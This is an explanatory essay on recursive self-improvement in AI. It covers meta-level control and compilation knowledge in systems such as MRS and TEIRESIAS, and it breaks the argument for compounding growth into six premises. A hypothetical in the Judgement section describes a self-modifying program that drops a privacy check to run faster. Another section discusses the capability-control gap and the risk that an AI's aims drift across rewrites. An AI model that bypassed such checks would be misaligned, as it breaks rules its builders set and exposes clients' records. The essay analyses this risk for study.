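# Recursive self-improvement: what a system must be able to do to its own reasoning procedures

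## Reasoning procedures and what it means for a system to improve its own

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its reasoning procedures and then uses the improved procedures to look for further improvements. If each round makes the next one quicker or larger, the system's ability grows at an increasing rate. According to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the result to be an abrupt jump in ability, while the economist Robin Hanson expects mostly a slow accumulation of small gains.

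The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

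This short argument starts with a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything. It leaves out what that machine, or a much weaker one, would have to do to its own reasoning to improve it, which depends on what a reasoning procedure is.

### Knowledge, inference and control

A simple kind of reasoning program stores its facts and rules separately from the procedure that draws conclusions from them. *Logic Programming* (Genesereth and Ginsberg, 1985) describes programs of this kind, in which the programmer writes down what is true and the machine chooses the operations. In one example, the program holds the facts that Art is Bob's father and that Bob is Cap's father, along with two rules: a father is a parent, and a parent of a parent is a grandparent. It holds no fact stating that Art is Cap's grandparent. To answer that question, it finds the grandparent rule, which replaces the question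 with two smaller ones (is Art a parent of someone, and is that someone a parent of Cap?), and it keeps replacing questions until only stored facts remain.

The inference engine does this work, and it contains no facts about families. Genesereth and Ginsberg used the same sort of engine to predict a digital circuit's output and find faulty components. A programmer can therefore add facts without changing the engine. Improving the engine matters more here because it helps with every subject the program has facts about, whereas a better fact about Art helps with questions about Art.

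At most moments the engine can take any of several valid steps. *Controlling Inference* (Smith, 1986) gives an example with a few rules about kinship and five facts about one family, where the task is to find all the siblings of a man named Rob. Working backward from the question, and ignoring that some rules can apply repeatedly, Smith counted more than forty possible steps, most of which do not help. Choosing which step to take next is called control, and knowledge of how to choose well is called control knowledge. Some programs store control knowledge in its own formal language.

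Object-level reasoning is about the problem itself, while meta-level reasoning is about how to reason about the problem. Genesereth's *An Overview of Meta-Level Architecture* (1983) makes the same distinction, using "base-level" for actions that achieve the program's goals and "meta-level" for actions that determine which base-level action to perform.

### Why the order of steps matters

Suppose someone asks a program for a senator whose child is a doctor. The database lists a hundred senators and a million doctors, and the program can look up anyone's parents or children. It could check each doctor's parents for a senator, which takes a million rounds, or check each senator's children for a doctor, which takes a hundred. Both methods return the same senators, because the order of the two conditions doesn't change who meets them, but the first takes about ten thousand times as much work.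 At a thousand rounds a second, the first search takes around 17 minutes and the second a tenth of a second.

Both searches use the same facts and rules of inference and differ only in control. *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (Kowalski, 1979) applies this division to algorithms in general. The logic component determines an algorithm's meaning, and the control component affects only its efficiency.

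However, no single order of conditions is right for every question. Prolog, a logic programming language, works through conditions in the order the programmer wrote them. To find Art's grandchildren, a Prolog program with its conditions in the usual order lists Art's children and then looks for a child of each. With the conditions reversed, it lists every parent-child pair in the database and checks whether each parent is Art's child. Genesereth and Ginsberg call this change "disastrous." But the reversed order is better for finding Coe's grandparents.

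Even a change that affects only efficiency can determine whether a system solves a problem at all. Smith considered a program that helps people use a computer's file system. A user asks for all files in a certain format that are longer than 100 pages and belong to a member of the user's directory group. Written in logic, this request has eight conditions, one of which is that a certain number is greater than 100. If the program starts with that condition and tries to list every number that satisfies it, it will never finish, even though the problem can be solved by taking the conditions in a better order. Extra hardware would do little to help, because eight conditions can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and trying them all at once would take a processor for each.

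Most early AI programs managed because their builders put the conditions in order by hand. Smith points out that this works for a medical program that faces the same question with every patient but fails for a system that must accept whatever people ask. Such a system has to choose the order itself. If it also became better at choosing, it would have improved its own reasoning in a modest but exact sense.

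### Self-modification, self-improvement and recursion

Even in this small setting, "better" needs a careful definition. Smith judged a control method by whether it still allows the steps needed to find the answers, how much work those steps take, and how much work goes into deciding on them. A method that takes very little work can still be worthless. Smith's example is a control procedure that rejects every possible step, so the program very quickly answers "I don't know" to every question.

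Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished three levels of self-changing software. At the lowest level, a program modifies its own code without improving it. At the second, it tunes itself but is unlikely to find a fundamentally more capable algorithm. At the highest level, recursive self-improvement, the system also "gets better at getting better," and could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one several times.

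The levels are easier to keep apart with cases that fall just short of each.

Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own program or parameters, whether or not the change helps. When a manufacturer updates a word processor, that is not self-modification, because the change comes from outside the system.

Self-improvement is self-modification that leaves the system better by some stated measure. Some computer viruses scramble their own code so that detection software will not recognize them. Each copy looks different and does the same thing as the last, so these viruses modify themselves without improving. (One could object that a virus which evades detection is a better virus. But the scrambling leaves the underlying algorithm as it was, and the hundredth copy is no better hidden than the second.)

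Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also makes the system better at finding later improvements. A chess program, for example, might score positions by adding up numbers for features such as a rook or a well-protected king. After every thousand games, a fixed rule adjusts the numbers toward values associated with winning. The program improves, perhaps a great deal, but the rule stays the same, and skill at chess doesn't help in designing such rules. For the process to become recursive, the program would also have to change the rule so that it found good numbers after fewer games.

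Adding hardware does not make a system recursively self-improving. Yampolskiy observes that almost any program runs better with more memory or a faster processor, but that buying these does not make it better at improving itself. Engineering a faster kind of memory would count as recursive self-improvement.

Yampolskiy also describes a true recursive self-improver as free of diminishing returns, with improvements that grow more substantial over time. This makes the most disputed conclusion part of the definition. It is clearer to use a separate term, compounding, for growth in which each round of improvement makes later rounds faster or larger. After fifty rounds, a system that gains a tenth of its original ability each round reaches six times its starting level, while one that gains a tenth of its current ability each round reaches about 117 times. Recursion alone does not guarantee the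 second kind of growth, because improvements could get harder to find more quickly than the system gets better at finding them.

The word "self" also raises a puzzle. If a system repeatedly replaces most of its code, it is unclear what has improved. Yampolskiy suggests thinking of this as a system building a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This avoids the puzzle, provided that the goals stay the same.

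### Why safety researchers care

People can test an AI system before they rely on it, but the results apply to the version they tested. Recursive self-improvement could quickly widen what Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the "capability-control gap," unless oversight improved at a similar pace. This gap is the difference between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can evaluate, monitor and interrupt. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control has become inadequate.

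The system's aims would also have to survive every rewrite. If each rewrite independently had a 99 percent chance of leaving those aims intact, they would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. These figures are invented, but they show why reliability that is good enough for a single rewrite could be far too low for a long series.

In 1965, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ..." Quotations of the passage sometimes leave out this condition, but a fuller version in a book on the reading service Bookmate includes it.

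### One program or a whole laboratory

So far "the system" has meant one program that changes itself. It can also mean something larger, such as an AI laboratory, including its researchers, computers and existing models. In a laboratory, a language model (a neural network trained on text) may write code and run experiments that are used in training its successor, while the researchers decide what to try and what to keep. The model need not change its own weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), and its successor may share none of them. But if the successor is more useful for building the next model, the laboratory as a whole has become better at improving its models.

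Yampolskiy distinguished direct from indirect recursive self-improvement. In the direct case, the system itself is responsible for all the modifications, while the indirect case includes teams of people and AI programs. He hesitated to call the indirect case self-improvement because, he wrote, computer scientists were already using better software tools to build better AI, but the scientists themselves remained unenhanced.

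People pass knowledge and infrastructure down the generations, which the Alignment Forum wiki counts as self-improvement, but not as the recursive kind, because everyone is still born with the same sort of brain. Whether that is fair depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. It is fair if the system is the brain, but looks doubtful if the system is science as a whole, including its libraries, instruments and computers. Computers help science make some discoveries much faster, and some of those discoveries lead to better computers.

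What a system must be able to do to its own reasoning depends on whether the system is a single program or a whole laboratory. A single program must be able to access its own reasoning procedure, change it, and tell whether the change has helped. A laboratory can divide those tasks among many people and machines, and no one part has to understand or modify itself. Good's argument fits the laboratory at least as well as the single program, since it requires only that a machine be able to design other machines.

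The difference also affects speed and control. A loop that includes people can go no faster than the steps that wait for them, and people have a chance to stop it at those steps. A program that needs nobody's approval doesn't have these limits, though it may well have others.

What counts as evidence also depends on whether the system is a single program or a whole laboratory. Many current AI agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the code and prompts around the model that let it act. An agent that performs better after rewriting its scaffold is evidence of what a single program can do to itself, but may have little bearing on how fast a laboratory can move. Faster progress at a laboratory does not establish that any of its models can improve itself. It may not even establish that the laboratory has become better at improving its models, because hiring more researchers or buying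 more chips also speeds up the work.

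## Writing down how to reason: control knowledge and compilation knowledge

To improve its own reasoning deliberately, a program needs that reasoning in a form it can read and change. Besides control knowledge, it needs compilation knowledge. This is knowledge of how to turn other knowledge into a faster form that gives the same or nearly the same answers. A driver planning a trip uses control knowledge to decide which part of the map to look at. If she then memorizes the turns, she has compiled the route, and her sense of which routes are worth memorizing is compilation knowledge.

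Control knowledge is easy to confuse with knowledge about a subject. *On the Efficiency of Meta-level Inference* (van Harmelen, 1989) separates them with two medical examples. An instruction to use cheap blood tests before expensive ones is medical knowledge, because it refers to blood tests. An instruction to use rules that mention cheap blood tests before rules that mention expensive ones is control knowledge, because it refers to the program's rules. A program can therefore sort its knowledge mechanically by checking what each sentence refers to. Control knowledge can still be specific to one subject, as in this example, but an instruction to use rules that take less computation first would apply in any subject.

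Every program has some control knowledge, if only in the way its author wrote the main loop. By van Harmelen's definition, this knowledge is explicitly represented only if the system can inspect and change it, and the changes affect the system's behavior. One Prolog system let programs read the central loop of its interpreter but not modify it, so van Harmelen did not count that loop as explicit. A comment in a program's source code does not meet the definition either, because editing it does not change how the program runs.

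### Heuristics as sentences

The idea of writing down control knowledge is almost as old as AI. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would hold both its facts and its heuristics (rules of thumb for finding solutions) as sentences in a formal language. Earlier programs that worked with logic kept their heuristics in the code.

McCarthy wanted programs that could learn as well as people do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but no existing method could have discovered an abstract principle of the game. McCarthy thought the main obstacle was how programs represented behavior. In machine code or a network of artificial neurons, a small but interesting change in behavior may have no simple description, so a program that tries changes at random will rarely find it. In a suitable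 language, the same change might take one sentence. He also thought a system meant to reach human-level intelligence should be able to improve nearly all of its behavior, and that "the improving mechanism should be improvable."

McCarthy's worked example is a trip to the airport. Given that a person is at a desk at home, that the car is also at home, and that the person can walk around the home and drive around the county, the program deduces that the person should walk to the car and drive. The harder part is finding the right premises among everything in memory. The Advice Taker would look under the goal of being at the airport, then under the goal of being anywhere, then under goals in general, and heuristics filed under each heading would direct the search. Anyone could improve the program's behavior by adding sentences, with little knowledge of how it worked, but a short list of "standing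 orders" would stay fixed except in major revisions.

When McCarthy presented the idea at a conference in 1958, nobody had started programming it. In the discussion, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to the premise that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. If "at" can mean "near", he pointed out, a chain of such steps would put everything near everything else.

A false premise like that can produce false answers, but bad control knowledge usually does less damage. In Kowalski's equation, algorithm = logic + control, the control component affects only efficiency. A program that experiments only with the order of its steps might become slow or never finish, but it won't start drawing false conclusions. This makes control a natural place for a program to begin changing itself.

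### Rules about rules

In the 1970s, a program called TEIRESIAS added explicit control knowledge to MYCIN, a medical program that identified the organisms causing infections. Davis and Buchanan's *Meta-Level Knowledge* explains that MYCIN tried every rule relevant to a question, which would become impractical as the number of rules grew. TEIRESIAS therefore added meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to use. When MYCIN took up a goal, it collected the relevant rules, looked for meta-rules about that goal, used them to reorder or shorten the list, and ran the rules that remained. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule put rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, ahead of rules mentioning another group of bacteria. Higher-level meta-rules could order the meta-rules themselves, with no limit on the number of levels.

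Meta-rules refer to other rules by description. The one about abscesses checks which bacteria the other rules mention, so it still works after someone edits or adds a rule. A programmer could get the same order by giving one group of rules priority 6 and the other priority 5. But Davis and Buchanan note that the numbers don't record why the order matters, and that someone could accidentally reverse it by changing one of them later. With a meta-rule, the programmer can see the strategy and change it in one place. Meta-rules also let the system explain both what it did and how it had decided to do it.

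Davis and Buchanan stress that meta-rules concern whether a rule is likely to be useful, not whether it is true. But MYCIN's rules were inexact, and it gathered evidence from all of them, so a meta-rule that wrongly discarded a relevant rule could still change the diagnosis. Reordering the rules is safer than leaving some out.

TEIRESIAS also derived some knowledge about its rules itself, by summarizing which topics tended to appear together in groups of rules. It used these summaries to check new rules. In an example about investment advice, an expert enters a rule that mentions a client's tax bracket and how closely the client follows the market. TEIRESIAS responds that most such rules also mention the client's investment experience, and offers to write the missing clause. It then updates the summaries with the new rule, which may make the next check more accurate. This is a small recursive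 loop, although a person supplies each rule and approves each suggestion.

### Genesereth's two agents

MYCIN's meta-rules reordered and discarded rules within a fixed search method. Genesereth designed a language that let a programmer describe the search method itself.

Genesereth's design has two agents. The base-level agent acts on an environment, such as a robot's surroundings or a database. The meta-level agent observes the base-level agent, works out what it should do next, and makes it do that. Genesereth compares the meta-level agent to the part of a computer that fetches the next instruction, except that choosing the instruction may require a lot of reasoning.

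The meta-level agent reasons with sentences about tasks, and three predicates do most of the work. APPLICABLE marks a task that the base-level agent could do now. PREFERRED relates two tasks and means that one should come before the other. RECOMMENDED marks a task that the base-level agent should do next. One axiom connects them:

> A task is RECOMMENDED if it is APPLICABLE and no other APPLICABLE task is PREFERRED to it.

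A short loop, called the scheduler, runs the system. On each pass, it advances a clock, looks for a task that it can prove is recommended, carries out that task, and records that it did so. All of the search strategy is in the axioms used to prove which tasks are recommended, so a programmer can change the strategy without changing the loop.

Suppose the program needs to prove something. If a rule has the right conclusion, one axiom makes working backward from it an applicable task. If a user could answer the question, another axiom makes asking the user applicable. When both tasks are applicable, a preference axiom can put working backward first, so that the program doesn't ask for things it could work out.

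If there are several goals to work backward from, another axiom prefers the one with fewer solutions. Further axioms can use a goal's depth, which is zero for the original goal and goes up by one with each level of subgoals. Depth-first search follows one line of subgoals as far as it goes before trying another. Breadth-first search explores all the goals at one depth before going deeper. In simplified notation, where goal 1 belongs to task 1 and goal 2 to task 2, Genesereth's axioms for the two methods are:

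```
Depth-first:    depth(goal 1) > depth(goal 2)  =>  PREFERRED(task 1, task 2)
Breadth-first:  depth(goal 1) > depth(goal 2)  =>  PREFERRED(task 2, task 1)
```

The axioms differ only in the order of the two tasks at the end. A program that could edit its own axioms could therefore change its method of search by swapping two terms, which is the kind of simple description McCarthy wanted. It could break itself just as easily by holding both axioms at once. For any two goals at different depths, each task would then be preferred to the other, and neither would be recommended. If every available goal had a different depth, the scheduler would have no task to run.

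The meta-level agent also needs accurate information about the base-level agent. It can get this by predicting the effects of each action, inspecting the base level when necessary, or relying on base-level actions that update its records automatically. If the information is wrong, even sound control axioms can lead it to the wrong task.

Genesereth and others tried this approach in MRS, a system for building programs that reason with stored knowledge. MRS treats its own workings as another subject to reason about, like geology or medicine, and applies the same inference methods to them. It uses separate symbols for things and for the names of things, so it can store both "John is large" and "the symbol for John is small" without contradiction. Genesereth (1981), in *The Architecture of a Multiple Representation System*, called MRS "completely modifiable" because a series of changes could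 turn it into any program. But MRS relied on its users to choose changes that would improve it, and included a consistency checker to protect them from fatal mistakes.

### The cost of control, and how to compile it away

Good control advice can save a lot of work, and Genesereth thought the savings could be exponential in some cases. But he warned that meta-level reasoning can take at least as much work as the reasoning it guides. Even a little of it adds some overhead, which is wasted wherever the advice saves nothing. Van Harmelen later measured this overhead and found it to be a significant problem.

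Genesereth's remedy was compilation. An ordinary program already fixes the order of its steps, so the computer spends no time working it out. If the control axioms fully determine what to do, a compiler can turn them into ordinary base-level code and remove the meta-level reasoning.

Partial compilation turns some of the control into fixed code but keeps a few "hooks" to the meta-level. In Genesereth's example, a graphics program has fixed routines for drawing, rotating and panning. Each routine consults the meta-level only to find the right procedure for the shape, and assumes there is just one. The compiler can also remove this hook where the program doesn't need the flexibility.

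In the earlier example, the program searches for a senator whose child is a doctor, among a hundred senators and a million doctors. Suppose its control rule is to prefer the goal with fewer solutions. At the start, the program could list either the senators or the doctors. The scheduler chooses the senators because there are fewer of them. For each senator, the program could then list either that senator's children or all the doctors. The scheduler chooses the children by the same rule, and the program checks whether any of them is a doctor.

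The program makes 101 control decisions to answer this question, one at the start and one for each senator. Suppose each decision takes a millisecond, the same as a round of search. The search and the decisions then each take about a tenth of a second, so control doubles the total time. The total is still far less than the 17 minutes taken by the search that starts with the doctors. But the decision is the same for all hundred senators, and it will be the same the next time someone asks.

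A compiler can work through the decisions once and write a program that contains only the resulting actions:

```
for each senator:
    for each child of that senator:
        if the child is a doctor, report the senator
```

The control rule is gone, and only its effect on the order of the steps remains. *Knowledge Base Compilation* (Highland and Iwaskiw, 1989) describes a similar technique for a complete set of stored knowledge. The technique determines what the inference engine would do with that knowledge and generates only the code needed to do it. In the senator example, if compilation takes ten seconds and saves a tenth of a second per question, it saves time overall after about a hundred questions.

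Suppose someone replaces the data with a list of ten thousand senators from many countries and twenty doctors from one hospital. The original control rule would start with the doctors and need twenty rounds. The compiled program would still start with the senators and need ten thousand. Its answers would be correct, but nothing in its code would show that the order had depended on the number of senators and doctors.

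Partial compilation could avoid most of this problem. The compiler could produce fixed code for both orders and keep one hook that compares the numbers at the start of each question. The program would then make one control decision per question instead of 101 and still adapt to new data.

Choosing among these options takes compilation knowledge, which might include a rule to fix the order completely if people ask the question often and the data rarely change, and to keep the hook otherwise.

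In practice, people supplied much of this knowledge. DART, a program built with MRS, diagnosed faults in computer hardware. Its developers first wrote facts about digital circuits and applied a general inference procedure to them. They then added control axioms to make the program more efficient, and finally compiled many of the axioms into the inference procedure, partly by hand. Genesereth considered a compiler for arbitrary control axioms the most important remaining work.

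Such a compiler would have particular difficulty with programs that improve themselves during use. Van Harmelen describes partial evaluation, which performs in advance the parts of a computation that depend only on information already available, as the main technique for reducing meta-level overhead. One problem he identified is that some programs change while they are running, as a self-improving program would.

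### From declarative to compiled knowledge

Knowledge can take forms intermediate between general facts and a finished procedure. In *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, Russell (1989) classifies knowledge by how it contributes to successful action, from fully declarative to fully compiled. Different combinations of these classes give different ways of making decisions. Compilation methods convert knowledge into a form that is faster to use but leads to the same, or approximately the same, behavior.

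Furcy (1999), summarizing a later book chapter by Russell and Eric Wefald, describes both ends of the range. An uncompiled agent makes each decision by combining three types of knowledge with a principle from decision theory, roughly that it should choose the action with the best expected result. For example, it might reason that dark clouds often bring rain, that an umbrella keeps people dry, and that getting wet is unpleasant. The most compiled agents go directly from what they sense to an action, such as taking an umbrella when there are dark clouds.

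Some conversions combine knowledge of one type to make more of the same type. For example, a program can combine the two family rules about parents and grandparents into a single rule that a father's father is a grandparent, and then skip the intermediate steps. Other conversions combine different types, as when a program turns facts about rain, umbrellas and comfort into a rule for action.

An exact compiled rule may need so many conditions that it takes up a lot of memory and is slow to check. Furcy describes a compromise in which a simpler, approximate rule supplies a quick default, and a more precise rule overrides it if there is time. *Planning Using Multiple Execution Architectures* (Ogasawara and Russell, 1993) applied a related idea to an underwater vehicle with four ways of making decisions, which differed in speed and correctness. The vehicle's meta-level control compared the value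 of planning further with that of carrying out its current default plan.

Russell and Wefald regarded meta-level knowledge as knowledge about how the object-level decision procedure operates, not as a fundamentally separate kind of knowledge. A system could therefore use the same range of forms for its control knowledge as for its object-level knowledge, reasoning carefully about which step to take in unfamiliar cases and using a compiled rule in familiar ones.

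Compiled knowledge is convenient to use but awkward to change. As a general rule, Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr (1979) advised programmers to make any part of a program that the program will modify as "separable, clean, and explicit as possible." For instance, if a program will modify its knowledge, that knowledge should be in separate modules. If it will also modify the conditions under which it applies each module, those conditions should be separate from the rest of the module.

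Lenat and colleagues also identified the central trade-off: compiling a sequence of actions makes it faster, but harder to interpret, interrupt and modify. Since a program may need both speed and flexibility at different times, they recommended keeping both forms, which they thought was worth the extra storage because storage was cheap and processing time was scarce. For example, a program could deduce that a dog is an animal from the facts that a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, but if it needed the answer often, it should store that too. But a stored answer can become outdated, so the program also has to decide when to work it out again.

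Lenat and colleagues wanted programs to make such choices by monitoring how they were used. For example, if one of several conditions turned out to be false more often than the others, the program could start testing that condition first. This would improve its control knowledge without anyone supplying the new order. But the improvement would last only if future questions resembled past ones, which Lenat and colleagues stated as an assumption of their approach. The compiled senator search depends on the same assumption, which is why new data could make it so slow.

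Developers who don't yet know which strategies work best have good reason to postpone compilation. *Partial Compilation of Strategic Knowledge* (1987) illustrates a gradual approach with PROTEAN, a program that solved geometric problems. Its developers began with flexible, declarative control, then fixed part of the plan, and eventually arrived at a complete procedure. The procedure may be enough for a finished program, but a program that will keep improving should also keep the declarative version, just as programmers keep their source code after compiling it.

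## The argument for compounding and its six premises

A program that represents its control and compilation knowledge explicitly can use its ordinary reasoning to improve that knowledge. The improvements would not necessarily compound, and the early designs for such programs had a more modest aim.

Doyle stated that aim in *Reflexive Interpreters* (1978), a thesis proposal at MIT. He wanted a way to control programs like McCarthy's Advice Taker, and concluded that researchers had to treat the problem solver itself "as a domain for problem solving." The program's interpreter, the part that carries out its instructions, would be written in the language it interprets, which would give the program a description of itself that it could reason about. The program would also record its current goals and actions, so that it could detect when it was going in circles or working inefficiently. If it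 could change its behavior by changing its description of itself, it could learn skills from experience. Doyle thought people could build such a program in 1978, but he did not suggest that its ability would grow at an increasing rate. Russell did not suggest this either. He proposed only that systems able to convert knowledge between all its forms might be more competent, efficient and flexible at the same time.

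Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is a more ambitious idea. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, defines seed AIs as systems designed to gain intelligence mainly through recursive self-improvement. According to the wiki, a system that improves its ability to improve itself will make exponentially more progress with each step.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reached a similar conclusion more carefully, dividing Good's argument into steps and asking what would justify each one. He argued that human-level AI can lead to something more intelligent only if people build it by an "extendible method," one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He thought programming, machine learning and artificial evolution were probably extendible. Biological reproduction isn't, at least without something like genetic engineering. Copying a human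 brain into a computer isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

None of these works contains the whole argument. The version here is assembled from all of them:

Suppose a program can read and change the knowledge that guides its reasoning, and is good at designing better ways to reason. It finds an improvement, checks it and adopts it. Because it uses the same inference engine for every subject, including the design of inference engines, it then finds the next improvement sooner, or finds a larger one. If improvements don't become too hard to find, and the program has what it needs to try them, its ability grows at an increasing rate.

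Chalmers's analysis makes this argument harder to dismiss because it doesn't require the program to start at human level, although he notes that people are the clearest example of a system that might be able to start the process. It also doesn't require the growth to continue forever, since a hundred rounds might be enough to go far beyond human ability.

The argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps a system create other systems with more of that ability. The same process will increase anything else people care about, such as the ability to do science, if it improves along with programming. Chalmers found this link more plausible for science than for happiness.

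The argument has six premises:

1. Access: the system can read and change its control knowledge and compilation knowledge.
2. Competence: the system can reason well about how to design inference procedures.
3. Self-application: the improved machinery is what searches for the next improvement.
4. Judgement: the system can tell improvements from damage, including damage to its aims.
5. Returns: improvements do not become harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them.
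6. Resources: nothing outside the program, such as computing power or experiments, sets the pace.

A system that meets all six could still fail to improve. It might not be inclined to, people might prevent it, or a disaster might intervene. Chalmers calls these possibilities "defeaters," and his conclusion applies only if none of them occurs.

### Taking away one premise at a time

Suppose a program answers questions from a large database during the day. At night it looks for better ways to order its searches and compile the results, tries each idea on a collection of old questions, and keeps the ones that help. Suppose also that all six premises are true of this program. If each premise could be made false while the other five stayed true, the premises are independent, and we can learn little about any one of them from evidence for the other five.

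#### Access

MRS, Genesereth's system for building reasoning programs, had a good deal of access to its own reasoning procedures. It carried out each operation according to a stored description of itself, so changing the description changed what it did. In an example from *MRS Manual* (Genesereth, Greiner and Smith, 1980), one stored sentence makes MRS answer questions by working backward through its rules. If a user replaces that sentence with one that specifies direct lookup, MRS stops drawing inferences and becomes an ordinary database.

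The imaginary program would lose access if its builders installed it as compiled code that it could neither read nor change. But it would still be good at designing inference procedures, so it could write a better program from scratch, and that program could write a better one in turn. Compounding could therefore continue through a series of successors, which is all that Good's argument required. The program would need to understand a method for making reasoners, and that method would have to be extendible in Chalmers's sense.

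A system could also lose access to its own reasoning procedures by improving itself. Doyle planned a compiler that would work from an explicit description of an interpreter, and pointed out that it could compile itself. The new compiler would have only an "implicit model" of the interpreter, so unless someone kept the original, the system would lose the description it could revise.

#### Competence

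MRS could read and rewrite its own inference procedures but could not design new ones, whereas the people who built it could design such procedures without being able to read or rewrite their own brains. Under the heading "Honesty," the MRS manual calls the system's capabilities "fairly rudimentary." It gives two examples of what MRS could do with further work, which are checking whether a method would ever finish before starting it and deciding whether to search a family tree upward or downward. The developers had not yet implemented either one.

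Chalmers raises the possibility that a more intelligent system might not be a better designer. Suppose the imaginary program is excellent at answering questions about its database but bad at designing search methods. The changes it tried each night would rarely help. People could still improve it easily by editing its axioms instead of rewriting its code, but progress would depend on how quickly they had good ideas.

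#### Self-application

In a laboratory that uses each AI model to help build the next one, self-application holds to the extent that the new model takes over the old one's part in that work. Self-application would fail for the imaginary program if its builders, as a precaution, always ran the nightly search on the original version of the engine. The program could still read and edit all of its control knowledge, and its answers during the day would get faster, but it would be no better at finding improvements on the hundredth night than on the first. It would probably improve at a steady rate until the easy improvements ran out.

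MRS had a less obvious version of this problem. Before answering a question, it ran a short routine to decide which method to use, and that routine always worked backward through the rules, whichever method it selected. If a user gave MRS a faster method for answering questions about geology, the routine would stay as slow as before until someone rewrote it too.

#### Judgement

Doyle's design included a simple way to detect damage, which works when mistakes produce visible errors. A compiled procedure is fast partly because it leaves out cases that seem unlikely. If one of those cases arises and causes an error, the program returns to the slower, more general procedure. If errors are frequent, it gathers new information and compiles the procedure again.

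Some damage would go unnoticed. Suppose the imaginary program has a rule against showing one client's records to another, and checking this rule takes time. One night it finds a search method that skips the check. None of the old questions involves a forbidden record, so the new method gives the same answers sooner. The program adopts it, wrongly believing that the change does no harm.

If the program makes mistakes only about its aims, the argument for compounding is unaffected. Its ability grows just as quickly, but it uses that ability for something its builders didn't want. If it also makes mistakes about its ability, it will keep harmful changes along with useful ones, and may get worse. People could prevent this by checking every change, but the program could then improve no faster than they could check.

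Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that current AI agents are in roughly this position. Even the most sophisticated self-improving agents they reviewed relied on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria. They also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, although a system might still be able to judge the particular changes it considers.

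#### Returns

Chalmers calls his most important assumption the "proportionality thesis." It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This covers both competence and returns, and it can fail on either. An intelligent system might be bad at design, which is a failure of competence. If the system is a good designer, it might still be approaching an upper limit or getting less from each round of work, and both are failures of returns.

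The premise holds if each round of work makes the imaginary program 10 percent more capable. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, however, a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. A program that improved like this would never be more than about 21 percent better than when it started, even if it could read all of its own code and judge every change perfectly.

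The wiki's claim that improving the ability to improve leads to exponential progress therefore depends on returns as well as self-application. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) disagree in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* about how abrupt the growth would be.

If this premise is false, a system can still improve, perhaps by a large amount. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* suggests that returns diminish at every level of a system, from its hardware to its main algorithm, but that gains at around thirty levels could multiply. A single 10 percent gain at each of thirty levels would make the system about 17 times as capable. The paper also argues that AI with general abilities could reach a mild form of superintelligence without recursive self-improvement.

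#### Resources

The imaginary program needs only a computer at night and a collection of old questions, so nothing outside it limits how fast it can improve. If it could test a new method only by using it on a week of real questions, it would have to wait a week to learn whether each method worked, however quickly it thought of new ones.

Much can depend on such delays, as in an argument that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are AI systems running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, although the laws of physics would stop the process at some point. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that it could happen without any increase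 in intelligence.

If a factory takes six months to make each new generation of chips, ten doublings take almost nine years instead of almost four, and no doubling can take less than six months. Speed still grows exponentially, but this is a weaker form of compounding, in which each round adds more speed than the last while the rounds stop getting much shorter.

### Does the knowledge have to be explicit?

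The argument starts from explicit control knowledge and compilation knowledge, but making this knowledge explicit is not sufficient. Even with explicit knowledge, MRS depended on its users to choose good changes.

Explicit representation clearly helps in some cases. Doyle's example is advice for a program facing a choice: if there are more than five options, reorganize the database so that fewer irrelevant ones come up. To use this advice, the program has to represent the fact that it is facing a choice and count the options, so a program whose choices are buried in compiled code can't use it. LessWrong's wiki makes a similar claim about whole systems, predicting that neural networks and large hand-coded projects such as Cyc would have a "harder time" improving themselves than a system designed for the purpose. Cyc is a huge collection of common-sense facts in a formal language, so on this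 view explicit knowledge about the world is not enough.

It is less clear whether explicit representation is necessary. Zhang and colleagues come closest to saying that it is. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build equally or more complex ones. His self-reproducing machine had two parts, a working mechanism and a tape that described it. By analogy, Zhang and colleagues propose that a system could fully improve itself without outside help only if it could obtain, and then change, a good enough description of the parts it is improving. They call this a "candidate" necessary condition, and add that a neural network would not need a literal copy of all its weights.

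Evolution is a possible counterexample. It produced human intelligence from much less intelligent animals, none of which could read a description of its own reasoning. Chalmers says evolution might count as an indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he reserves "creation" for something more direct. Evolution was also very slow, so it may show only that improvement is possible without explicit representation, and not that improvements can compound rapidly without it.

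Machine learning is harder to classify. A neural network's skill is spread across its weights, where neither people nor the network can easily read it, but the algorithm that trained the network is ordinary code. A system that could not explain how it reasons might still understand that algorithm well enough to improve it and train a better successor. If that counts as access, a system may need explicit knowledge of how to produce a good reasoner, but not of how its own reasoning works.

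## How much of itself a system must be able to read and change

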